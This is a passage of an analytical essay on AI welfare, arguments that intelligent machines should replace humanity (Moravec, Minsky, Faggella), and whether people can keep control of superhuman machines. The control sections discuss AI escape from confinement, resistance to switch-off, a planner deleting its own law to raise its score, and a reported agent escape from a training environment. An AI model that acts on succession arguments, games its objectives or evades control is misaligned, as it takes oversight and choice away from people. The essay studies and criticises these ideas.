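Researchers now study these conflicts. "Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?" (2025), by the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, examined whether common safety methods would be wrong if AI systems were moral patients. Long and Sebo had earlier led *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report arguing that there was a realistic possibility of conscious or morally significant AI in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. Their argument resembles the one in Wieringa's letter, but they called for estimates of probability, whereas he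 relied on empathy.

Anthropic announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025. That August it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, and in November it promised to preserve the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it had publicly released. In Freitas's terms, this promise protects a right to storage but not a right to run. The company states in its constitution for the models that it doesn't know whether Claude is a moral patient. These measures are easy to justify even if the probability that it is one is low, because they require little of the company. They don't address LaChat's question of whether a company this uncertain should be making such systems at all.

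Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with McCarthy. In an August 2025 essay he argued that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He worried about systems that only seem conscious because he expected users to become attached to them and campaign for their rights.

American legislators have tried to settle the legal question in advance. Liebman (2026) analysed the country's "nonpersonhood statutes" and what they mean for nature, animals and AI. A 2024 Utah law, for example, forbids the state to grant legal personhood to AI, animals or bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from marriage and declaring them nonsentient, though a law can't determine whether a machine is able to suffer.

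Such statutes may not last. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, warned that because American law develops by analogy, it could eventually recognise some form of AI personhood modelled on the rights of corporations. Willick had expected courts to reason in much the same way.

Pope Leo XIV raised a different objection on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News (October 2026) reported in "Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development". The risk is real where personhood would let a company blame its product. Solum's insured trustee shows how that might happen, since the insurer would pay for the harm and the people who designed a faulty program would pay nothing. The objection is weaker against protecting machines that can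 suffer, if any ever exist. A country could make it a crime to torment an AI system, as many countries do with dogs, without letting the system own property or take the blame for its maker.

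## Would it be good for intelligent machines to replace humanity?

Solum answered the fear that AIs might take over by saying that people should not create dangerous ones. Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist, thought that people would create such machines anyway, that the machines would eventually displace humanity, and that this would be a good thing. He argued this in *Mind Children* (1988) and in *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989), a chapter subtitled "A Genetic Takeover Underway" that grew out of Langton's 1987 workshop on artificial life.

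### Moravec's argument

People inherit genes from their parents and culture from other minds, through example, language, books and, more recently, machines. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, judged that culture already held far more information than the genes and was changing much faster. He thought culture still needed human bodies to keep it going, but that once machines could repair, reproduce and improve themselves, it could pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. Our DNA would then be "out of a job", as he wrote in *Mind Children*.

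Moravec took the term "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that life began as clay crystals that copied their own patterns as they grew. Some crystals gained an advantage by making carbon compounds, which eventually became able to reproduce without the clay. Moravec compared people to the clay. Cairns-Smith's theory remains a hypothesis, and even if it is true, the clay did not benefit from the takeover.

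Put in order, Moravec's argument is roughly this:

1. Human culture already develops largely outside our genes.
2. Machines will become able to maintain, copy and improve themselves.
3. Competition between companies and countries will make this hard to stop.
4. A culture that keeps growing will survive dangers that would destroy a smaller one.
5. What matters most about people is their minds and culture, not their biology.
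6. The machines will carry on what matters.
7. People should therefore accept the machines as their heirs.

The first four claims are about facts, and someone could accept them all and still think the outcome would be terrible. The fifth is a value judgement. The sixth depends both on how the machines turn out and on what is worth preserving.

### How well the predictions hold up

Few people would dispute that culture develops outside the genes. A baby born today has much the same genes as one born in the last ice age but may grow up to write software. A library can't read its own books or reproduce itself, though, so the argument depends on machines that can keep a culture going.

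Moravec estimated when such machines would arrive by comparing the human retina with computer vision programs. He thought matching the retina would take about a billion calculations a second, and matching the whole brain about 10,000 times as many. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected machines to equal people by about 2040. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, objected to this calculation, saying that scientists knew too little about the parts of the brain to rely on it much.

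Moravec's forecast looks better now than it did then, although he was wrong about how machines would acquire common sense. He expected robots to learn it by moving around in the physical world, but language models acquired a good deal of it from text. In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), Teslo reported that many people in San Francisco thought AI systems that build their own successors might be only months away. Such systems would still need people to make their chips and run their power stations, so they would not yet be independent in Moravec's sense.

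Moravec argued that a country that gave up automation would lose to richer or better armed rivals, and its reasons for giving it up would then stop mattering. This is good reason to doubt that one country could stop the process alone, but less reason to doubt that many countries could stop it together. Moravec dismissed a worldwide agreement as unlikely.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build an artificial brain in Japan, expected much fiercer resistance. In essays from the 1990s, he argued that "artilects", his word for artificial intellects, might become so superior to people that they would treat us as we treat insects. He predicted that whether to build them would become the main political question of the twenty-first century. "Cosmists" would see building godlike machines as humanity's purpose, "Terrans" would go to war to prevent it, and billions of people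 would die. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists and continued his work.

A war on that scale is pure speculation, and de Garis gave little reason to think that the two sides would fight before trying to regulate the technology. But he recognized that people may try to stop a development they consider monstrous, a possibility Moravec mostly overlooked. The development is no longer inevitable if enough people try to stop it.

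Moravec's claim about growth has some mathematics behind it. Suppose a civilisation has a 10% chance of destruction in each century. Its chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and its chance of lasting a hundred is less than 1 in 30,000. Now suppose that the civilisation spreads so quickly that the risk halves every century, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Its chance of surviving forever is:

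0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

A culture that grows fast enough can therefore have a good chance of never dying out. This reasoning holds for dangers like asteroids, which can't hit a thousand planetary systems at once, but not for dangers that spread along with the culture. Moravec himself described one such danger in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), where he expected the machines that settled space to consume any neighbour that failed to keep up. The calculation is also only about whether a culture survives, and the surviving culture might not include people.

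### Is the mind what matters?

Moravec openly disliked the human body. He complained of "very insistent drives" that took enormous effort to satisfy, according to Lingua Franca, a magazine about academic life. In *Mind Children* he called people uncomfortable half-breeds, part biology and part culture. He held that a person is the pattern of activity in the head and body, and continues as long as that pattern does, whatever it runs on. In *The Reference Library*, a review of Moravec's next book, Easton (1999) drew out the implication that if our minds are what make us most distinctively human, the children of our minds are our children in a more important sense than the children of our bodies.

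Moravec showed that biology may not be what matters, and most people would agree, since few parents love a child for its DNA. But parents love a particular person, not the information in that person's head. If their child died, it would be little comfort that a machine knew everything the child had known. So Moravec's point about biology doesn't establish that culture matters apart from the people who live in it.

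The novelist and poet Brad Leithauser (1989) raised a different doubt in *No Loyalty to DNA*, published in the *New Yorker*. He called *Mind Children* "a tonic book" but thought that Moravec had neglected its moral and psychological side. He suggested that a being that cannot die may not be human, so people might make themselves extinct on the day they became immortal. Readers understand *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* partly because they too are helpless before death, and an immortal might study such works without being moved by them. Much of human culture therefore depends on the biology that Moravec wanted to leave behind, but immortality could still be good, since people might gladly give up *Hamlet* to keep their friends.

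Joseph Weizenbaum was far harsher and called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to the science fiction writer Charles Platt. Platt reported the comparison in *Superhumanism*, his 1995 *Wired* interview with Moravec, but did not give Weizenbaum's reasons. The comparison is unfair if it means that Moravec wanted anyone killed, but it makes more sense as a warning about any theory that ranks one kind of being above another and treats the disappearance of the lower kind as progress.

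Moravec replied to such criticism that he didn't consider the change a demise. He told Platt that the robots would continue humanity, and would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children does its parents. But children don't usually cause their parents' deaths, and Moravec expected the machines to take over the Earth for their own purposes, in a "swift and painless" way. People could still object to being killed for their planet, even painlessly.

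He also said that nobody would force the change on anyone. People would choose to buy a cleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that talked and seemed to care about them. Each purchase could be sensible, but a person who buys a cleaning robot hasn't agreed to the end of humanity. In the same interview he compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said that those who disliked progress would get used to it. If the change will happen whatever people do, their purchases don't amount to consent.

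### Would the heirs inherit our values?

Even someone who accepts that minds matter more than bodies needs a reason to think that the machines would preserve what is good about human minds. Moravec's reasons, given at different times, were that the machines would be descended from us, that they would be interested in their own past, and that human minds could be copied.

The simplest argument is the appeal to descent. In 1991 Moravec described intelligent machines as "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that a household robot would work out what made its owner happy and try to provide more of it, and that it would describe itself as loving when it observed its own behaviour.

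But a machine can learn what people value without valuing it, as Carbonell's program did when it reasoned like a conservative. In Moravec's own designs for advanced robots, powerful modules simulate the world and reason about it, while much simpler conditioning modules determine which outcomes the robot likes. An engineer, or the robot itself, could pass on everything in the reasoning modules and change the conditioning modules. A human child at least starts with a brain much like its parents' brains, including a capacity for pain and affection, yet many children reject their parents' values. Moravec also expected robots to develop "purposes of their own" as they made more decisions, so even robots that started with human values might not keep them.

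His second reason was that the machines would remember us. He told Platt that they would be interested in people, just as people are interested in how life on Earth began. With enough computing power, they might even reconstruct human history and run it again. An excerpt printed with Blair's interview describes a growing region of thinking machinery that memorises everything it consumes, including whole living worlds. The inhabitants of those worlds continue as simulations without noticing.

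Penrose called the reconstruction of the past "a total misconception" because nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough to calculate backwards from it. Even if machines could do it, their interest in the past wouldn't guarantee that they cared about the people in it or shared human values. Biologists who are fascinated by the origin of life still wash bacteria off their hands. A historian can know everything about the Roman slave trade without sharing the traders' values, and might harm the slaves by making them live through it again. Moravec joked that the machines would use data compression to leave out whatever wasn't important, but machines with different values might disagree with us about what is important.

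### Copying a mind

If a machine begins as an exact copy of a person, it should begin with that person's values. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon making such a copy. It opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top few millimetres of the brain, and writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the program. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue, and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in a new body.

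Penrose found this horrific and thought the test with the button proved nothing. The brain works so subtly that a patient might not notice the loss of a small part. As the surgeon removed more, less of the patient would remain to notice, and awareness could fade without anyone reporting it. The surgeon has also tuned the program to send the same signals as the tissue it replaces, so the patient will say "no difference" whether or not awareness remains, and the test can confirm only that the copy behaves like the original.

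Penrose's review described three views of the mind. Moravec assumed, without argument, that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Searle held that a computer could imitate a brain perfectly without being conscious. Penrose himself believed that the brain does something no computer can do, and that computers would therefore never become intelligent and would always serve people. AI has since made Penrose's view hard to maintain, at least about what machines can accomplish. Searle's view could still be right, and Penrose pointed out that Moravec's future would then be dismal, because unconscious robots would rule a planet whose conscious inhabitants had given up their bodies.

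When Platt raised the subject, Moravec asked how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it seemed conscious and said it was. That is a fair question for someone who wants to mistreat the robot, but a poor defence of letting robots replace everybody, because if they aren't conscious there may be no experience left on Earth. Since replacing humanity can't be undone, anyone who proposes it should have to supply evidence that the robots are conscious.

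The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles attacked the idea that a mind is a pattern that can move from one body to another. *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) begins with her astonishment that someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe it. She traced the belief to the 1940s and 1950s, when engineers such as Claude Shannon defined information without reference to its meaning or to whatever carried it. That definition was very useful for designing telephone systems, but Hayles argued that people later came to treat information as if it could exist without a body. She held that information always needs some physical form, and that the form makes a difference.

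Moravec could have replied that his patient does get a body, with a choice of style and colour. The real disagreement is over how much a new body would change someone, and his own story suggests it would change them a great deal. In the 1991 version, the patient speeds up their thinking 10,000 times and finds conversation with old friends unbearably slow. The patient edits their mind to put off boredom, then enlarges their memory. Moravec responds with "That's life" when the friends soon complain that the patient has become more like a machine than the person they knew.

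Consciousness may matter less for passing on a person's values than for that person's survival. An accurate copy of a generous person would go on giving money away even if it felt nothing. But the robot surgeon needs a complete understanding of the brain, so very capable machines must exist before the first copy does, and their values must come from somewhere else. A copied mind that can rewrite itself may also drift away from its original values through many small changes, each of which seemed reasonable at the time.

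### What competition does to values

By 1994 Moravec had described how this drift might go. Companies run by robots would move into space, where the situations their built-in laws covered would seldom arise. They would redesign themselves without asking human voters, and the laws would gradually matter less. Moravec expected that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter", because forethought would help the companies only a little.

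Selection does not depend on whether a value is good. Suppose that one group of machines expands by 10% a year, and another by 9% because it leaves some planets alone for the creatures living there. After 500 years the first group will be almost a hundred times as large as the second. A value that slows growth very little can last much longer. If remembering humanity slows the second group by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the first will be only about 5% larger after 500 years. Moravec told Platt that preserving us in simulation would take very little of the machines' resources. He may have been right about a stored record, but leaving the Earth to its inhabitants would mean giving up far more.

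Moravec gave two reasons to hope that the machines would stay decent. They would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of time-tested principles, since nobody could predict what would happen without them. They would also deal with one another for a very long time and remember who had cheated. As with Danielson's tournaments, the second reason doesn't extend to humans who have little to offer, as would be the case for people on a slow, backward Earth. Moravec thought that humans who waited too long to transform themselves might routinely be eaten, but he also had some faith that superior intelligence would settle most conflicts peacefully.

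### Minsky's gentler version

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from the limits of human lifespan and memory. Benjamin Franklin lived to 84, and nobody has lived twice as long. In experiments that the psychologist Thomas Landauer reviewed, people retained no more than about 2 bits of information a second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a century would retain about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc can hold.

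Minsky expected people to deal with these limits one at a time. Doctors would replace worn-out organs, then attach devices to the brain, and finally replace every part of the brain with something better. People would turn themselves into machines this way, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" and concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

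Gradual change gives a better chance of preserving values than building new minds from scratch, because at each stage a person with human values decides what to change next. But Minsky also wanted to build new minds, and he asked, without answering, what they should know, how many there should be, and "who should decide their attributes?" He wrote that no popular ethical system could cope even with the problems people already faced, and that traditional ethics paid too much attention to individuals and too little to larger things such as cultures and sciences. Ten years earlier he had warned that a slight accident of design might lead powerful machines to put their own goals first. Here he said little about that danger, apart from advising care with anything that can reproduce.

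Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. His scientist friends, however, wanted centuries more to work on their problems. He found the majority's attitude worrying and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous. Such informal polls prove little, but if people are to choose their successors, it matters that most of those he asked didn't want even the first step, longer lives, and that Minsky treated their answer as a fault in them.

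### McCarthy's reader's report

*Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986) is a letter to Howard Boyer of Harvard University Press, in a computer file dated 31 December 1986. In it, McCarthy recommended publishing the manuscript, mainly because it had so many interesting ideas, though he found only some of them convincing.

He then listed nine things to fix. The history of computers was dull, the references were incomplete, and an attractive passage on "skyhooks", cables for lifting things into space, had little to do with the rest. Moravec had misspelled von Neumann's name. McCarthy also complained that many of the ideas for building extremely small computers "involve wishful thinking" and that Moravec didn't admit this enough. In his rough notes he wrote more generally that the book should be franker about its wishful thinking.

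McCarthy's most technical complaint was about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Moravec had written that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³. This is true of the ordinary method, which uses 8 multiplications for two-by-two tables. But 7 are enough, and applying the same trick repeatedly to larger tables reduces the total to about *n*²·⁸. McCarthy noted that none of these errors affected Moravec's main points.

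McCarthy did not object anywhere in the letter that replacing humanity might be wrong, but one letter can't show that leading AI researchers didn't mind the idea. Publishers ask readers whether a book is accurate and likely to sell, and McCarthy answered those questions. He may have had moral objections and thought them irrelevant. He may also have heard these ideas for years, since he had run the Stanford laboratory where Moravec did his doctoral work. The last line of his notes is "214 hierarchy, inevitability", which suggests that something on page 214 bothered him, though he left it out of the letter. The file does show that a leader of the field read the argument two years before the public did and treated it as entertaining futurism that needed better references.

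### "Worthy successors" in 2025 and 2026

Moravec wrote in 1991, and again in 1994, that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view". Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, now holds symposiums under the title "Worthy Successor" and hosts a podcast, *The Trajectory*, on how to define and create one. According to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. These sources don't show that he took the phrase from Moravec.

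Faggella improved on Moravec in one respect by making worthiness a condition that a machine might fail to meet. In a recorded conversation, Wright and Faggella (2026) discussed which succession scenarios to avoid and whether it matters if AI is sentient. If sentience does matter, asking a machine is not yet a way to check whether it qualifies, because of Birch's gaming problem.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, attended one of the symposiums and argued that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella replied that it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

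A commenter in the online discussion *Alignment and succession* gave a better argument against ruling out succession. Saying that humans should keep control just because they have it now relies on "might is right", so a defender of human control has to say what makes humans valuable, such as consciousness or kindness, and then admit that some other being might have more of it. The commenter accepted that many forms of succession would be bad and that people should be very careful about changes they can't reverse.

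This seriously challenges the view that only humans can matter, but it is a much weaker argument for replacing humanity. If a couple could have a child who would be kinder and happier than they are, that might be a reason to have the child, but not a reason for the couple to die. The universe is large, as Moravec often pointed out, so better beings could presumably live somewhere without removing the people already here.

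David Shapiro, a writer on AI, used to think it would be good for machines to replace humanity. After changing his mind, Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, still thought the case for replacement deserved serious consideration. No law of physics makes people permanently superior to machines, and a machine could redesign its body and mind in ways that no animal can. Both points are true, but they concern ability rather than value. A being that can change itself completely is more adaptable than a person, but whether it is more valuable depends on what it changes into.

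In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher who opposes all these plans, distinguishes people who want AI to replace us from those who want to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds. Torres thinks the second group is more influential and that the debate leaves it out. Many in that group reject the first group's view. Moravec put both possibilities into a single sentence and treated the difference as a matter of perspective. The result might be much the same for someone who doesn't want to upload, but someone who does would die in the first case and live on in the second.

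In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk did not say there what should happen to the bootloader afterwards. Torres (2026) recorded in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

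A more common view among people who build AI may be resignation. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that a permanent loss of human control was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that it was better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people she met in San Francisco considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better possibilities. In December, Marshall warned in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026) that key decisions across society could soon pass from people to machines.

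These people share Moravec's belief that nobody can stop the process, but not his enthusiasm for where it leads. They also need an answer to the question he never settled, since an AI that rules people permanently must have good values from the start and keep them. The employee called the AI benevolent, but he only hoped it would be.

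## Could people stay in control of machines more capable than themselves?

Moravec expected machines to replace humanity in the long run, but he thought people could govern them for several generations first. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, written in May 1994, he explained how a retired human population might control companies run entirely by robots far more intelligent than any person. Few other writers of the time went into as much detail.

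### Moravec's robot companies

Moravec's plan follows from his prediction that robots would develop in four generations, each lasting about a decade. Second-generation robots would learn through "conditioning modules", small separate programs that made a robot more or less likely to repeat its recent actions. One module might discourage whatever the robot was doing when it hit a wall, and another might respond when its owner said "good!" or "bad!". The third generation would also simulate the world, so a robot could try out an action before taking it. The fourth, from about 2030, would reason, and could turn an instruction as general as "earn a living" into a detailed plan.

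A robot company would have the same parts on a much larger scale, with reasoning modules to plan and much simpler conditioning modules to determine its goals. Suppose a food company's reasoning modules found two ways to cut costs, one of which would make some customers ill. The reasoning modules would predict the profits and the illnesses, and the conditioning modules would choose between the plans.

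Moravec wanted these modules to contain an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, perhaps all of corporate law, including human rights and rules against monopolies. Each law would have a weight to settle conflicts, which would avoid the rigidity of Asimov's strict ranking.

Moravec's companies would have "no desire to cheat", even when nobody was watching, whereas an ordinary company may break the law if it expects to get away with it. He admitted that his companies might sometimes find "creative interpretations" of their laws, so he expected a period of tuning to make the laws work as intended. If a law forbade selling dangerous toys, for instance, and a company gave them away in cereal boxes, someone would have to amend the law.

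A company might still go wrong through an accident, an unforeseen interaction or human malice. "Police" clauses in the core laws would therefore make lawful companies act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or, if necessary, by force. Other clauses would limit collusion and require any company that grew too large to split into competing ones. People could also fine a company, dissolve it or change its software directly.

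In Moravec's proposal, only humans would vote. Since robots would do nearly all the productive work, he suggested that the United States tax the robots' companies and pay everyone a pension, by gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Voters would then have a strong interest in keeping the companies obedient. The companies would also depend on human customers for most of their income.

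Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in servitude. Enslaving a person takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, because people inherit needs that conflict with slavery. A machine has only the needs its builders give it, so he argued that they could build it to enjoy serving. As evidence, he cited worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers, which evolution had already produced.

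These examples show that a creature can be strongly motivated to serve others. But mothers and worker insects mostly serve close relatives, and their motives evolved over millions of years, so the examples don't show that an engineer could make a machine enjoy exactly the right thing. For example, a company that enjoyed satisfying its customers might find it easier to make them less demanding than to make better products.

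### Who would tune the laws?

Moravec did not say who would do the tuning. People can easily see what is wrong with dangerous toys in cereal boxes, but a far more intelligent planner might find a loophole that no human would recognise. People would then have the same problem as Henry Thompson's supervisor, who pushes a button whenever a light comes on. If robot companies tuned one another instead, the companies doing the tuning would also need well-tuned laws.

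The conditioning modules would also have trouble supervising the planner, because they can evaluate a plan only by its simulated results. If the simulation leaves out the sick customers, the modules have no basis for rejecting the plan under the law against poisoning people, however well that law is written.

Another problem arises if the planner can change the modules that judge it, as Eurisko's rules could change their own scores. Suppose a company gets one point for every million dollars it earns and loses 100 points for each person it harms. It is considering three plans.

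| Plan | Earnings | People harmed | Score under the present law | Score the modules would show afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obey the law | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Break the law | 5 | 1 | −95 | −95 |
| Delete the law, then do the same | 5 | 1 | −95 | 5 |

If the company judges every plan by its present law, it gains nothing by deleting that law, because a plan that hurts someone still counts as bad. But if it only wants its modules to show the highest score, its best plan is to delete the law. Moravec's description fits both designs. He wrote that the modules define how desirable an outcome is, which suggests the first design, but also that they adjust the robot's habits after it acts, which could lead to the second.

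The first design is safer, but it makes tuning harder. Suppose voters want to add a penalty for harming animals. A company that judges the change by its present law will expect to earn less and get nothing it values in return, so it has a reason to resist. Moravec expected well-adjusted companies to be "happy to die to ensure their legality", and he could have added a law requiring them to accept amendments. But a company could obey that law and still try to influence how amendments were written. AI safety researchers now call a machine's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility", and they have found it difficult to define without leaving such gaps.

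The police clauses would help against a single rogue company if the lawful companies were stronger, but not if every company had the same badly written law, because none would recognise the others' behaviour as a crime.

### What Moravec expected beyond Earth

Moravec intended these controls only for Earth, where he considered freely growing superintelligence too dangerous. He expected high taxes on large, dangerous facilities to drive companies' research into space. People who wanted to turn themselves into powerful robots would have to leave Earth too. They would give up their vote, their pension and their legal standing as humans, and receive enough money to set up a home in space. Voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy modified to prefer staying.

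People would therefore stay in charge partly by sending the most powerful minds out of reach. Emigrants would have no built-in laws, and the laws of companies orphaned in space would gradually matter less. Moravec also expected space to develop faster than Earth, because life there would be less restricted and more competitive. He proposed extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but gave no reason to think that Earth would win. His scheme might give people a few comfortable generations, but after that their safety would depend on how their former employees and neighbours chose to treat them.

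### Drexler's machines that check one another

Eric Drexler had suggested another approach in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about molecular nanotechnology. He distinguished "technical AI", which would solve problems in science and engineering, from "social AI", which would deal with people in a humanlike way. He thought technical AI could be built without social AI. Evolution had designed wings and eyes without a mind, and Eurisko had designed a winning fleet without human ambition. A machine might therefore be brilliant at engineering without wanting power or freedom.

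Drexler also wanted machines to check one another's work. Engineers already use several components to do the same job in case one fails, but identical components can share a design fault, so he recommended using different designs. Suppose a checking program misses a dangerous flaw one time in ten. Three checkers that fail independently will all miss it one time in a thousand. If they share a design fault, they may all miss it one time in ten, as often as a single checker would.

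Checking a design before anyone uses it is better than Moravec's policing when a mistake could be irreversible. But even checkers that are built differently and share no fault might fail together if each had something to gain by approving a bad design.

A machine without human ambition could still be dangerous. Minsky's chess player, which he reportedly described to Drexler about four years later, would seek the universe's resources just to play better chess. Drexler's engineers would be safest if each worked on a limited problem and then stopped, since they would have little use for anything beyond it.

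### Why others thought control would fail

The pessimists doubted that any restraint would hold against a much more intelligent machine. In a 1970 paper quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, I. J. Good argued that people could not rely on being ready to switch off the power, because such a machine could stop them. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. He also called for an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

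Good's comparison with politicians shows how hard this would be. Voters can't see politicians' motives, so they judge politicians by their records and vote against those who have done badly. If nobody can remove a machine once it is powerful, people will have to know its motives before it has much of a record.

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a similar warning when Pamela McCorduck interviewed him for her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979). He was fairly sure that machines would eventually have goals of their own, whatever people did, and he thought it would be very hard to keep a machine enslaved if it was a million times more intelligent than its owner. He also thought that pulling the plug would not work, whatever the machine's real motives were. This is a reason to worry even about a machine that seems friendly, since people who misjudged it might be unable to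 correct their mistake.

Vernor Vinge answered Drexler by name at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered physical confinement "intrinsically impractical" because a mind that thought much faster than its keepers would eventually get free.

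He asks readers to imagine being locked up themselves, which assumes that the machine wants to get out. One of Drexler's automated engineers might not care where it was. But a machine with a large enough goal might want freedom as a means to achieve it. Whether a machine would try to escape therefore depends on its goal.

Vinge also objected that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competitors would therefore build more dangerous machines. Muehlhauser found much the same dilemma in a 1966 text by Cade, who wrote that a country would make its machine less useful by restricting the information the machine received, but would surrender control to it by imposing no restrictions.

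This is a serious problem for armies, which may gain a great deal by accepting a risk to everyone else. It is less serious where the buyer bears the risk. A bank would not prefer an accounting program that was slightly faster but sometimes stole the deposits. Like Moravec, Vinge doubted that governments could agree to forgo an advantage.

Unlike Good, Vernor Vinge did not conclude that motivation matters most. He thought people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions, and he considered using computers to make humans more intelligent. He had hoped this would be clearly safer, but decided it was not, because people have inherited a tendency to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

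Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, gave a simple version of the pessimistic case in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species, that machines may soon become more intelligent than humans, and that machines will then dominate the Earth.

Warwick's conclusion that more intelligent machines would take over depends on an assumption about what those machines would want. Humans came to dominate by using their intelligence to get things they wanted, such as food, land and safety for their children. Warwick showed at most that more intelligent machines could take over. Whether they would do so depends on their motives, as Good had pointed out.

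### How fast, how many, and where the motives are

Much of the disagreement between Moravec and the pessimists comes from different assumptions about the machines.

Tuning the laws takes time, so it matters how quickly the machines improve. In Moravec's forecast, a robot's computing power increases about thirtyfold with each ten-year generation. If voters take two years to notice a bad law and amend it, the machines will have roughly doubled in power. If their power doubled every month instead, it would grow about 17-million-fold in that time, and the amendment would apply to machines quite unlike the ones that caused the problem.

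Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, explained how such rapid change might occur in "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985). As in Good's intelligence explosion, machines do the research that improves machines. Suppose that researchers first double the machines' abilities in two years. If the machines now do the research twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time is:

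2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In this simple model, progress becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff called such a moment an "infinity point". Nothing physical can become infinite, so some limit would intervene, but a great deal might happen first. The result depends on every doubling being equally difficult. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the machines' extra speed only makes up for the extra difficulty, and every doubling still takes two years.

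Vinge thought the change might take only days or months and might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He also wrote that it might never happen if single brain cells compute far more than most people believed. Computers could then be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off before they caught up.

Moravec's police need many machines of similar strength. If progress is slow, a rogue company that is six months ahead will be only slightly more powerful than the others, and together they can stop it. If progress is very fast, the same lead might make it stronger than all the others combined. The tuning also works better when progress is slow, so sudden progress could defeat both the tuning and the policing at once. Having many machines isn't enough, because they might cooperate against people.

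Moravec's plan also required a machine's motives to be in a separate part that people could find and edit. That was a reasonable requirement for a designer in 1994, but modern language models have the scattered values that Clarke worried about. During training, a separate program often scores the model's answers, much as a conditioning module would, but the finished model usually works without it. Developers can train the model further, but they can't inspect a module that lists its laws.

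A planner whose motives are entangled with the rest of its program has no separate motive module to tamper with. But people can't easily inspect or correct those motives either, so Good's advice to watch a machine's motivation becomes harder to follow.

### Limits on capability in 2026

People could wait to build a more capable machine until they are sure they can control it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits of this kind. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

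Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far machines may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment. They said the pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. Such rules would directly answer Vinge's argument about competition if companies followed them.

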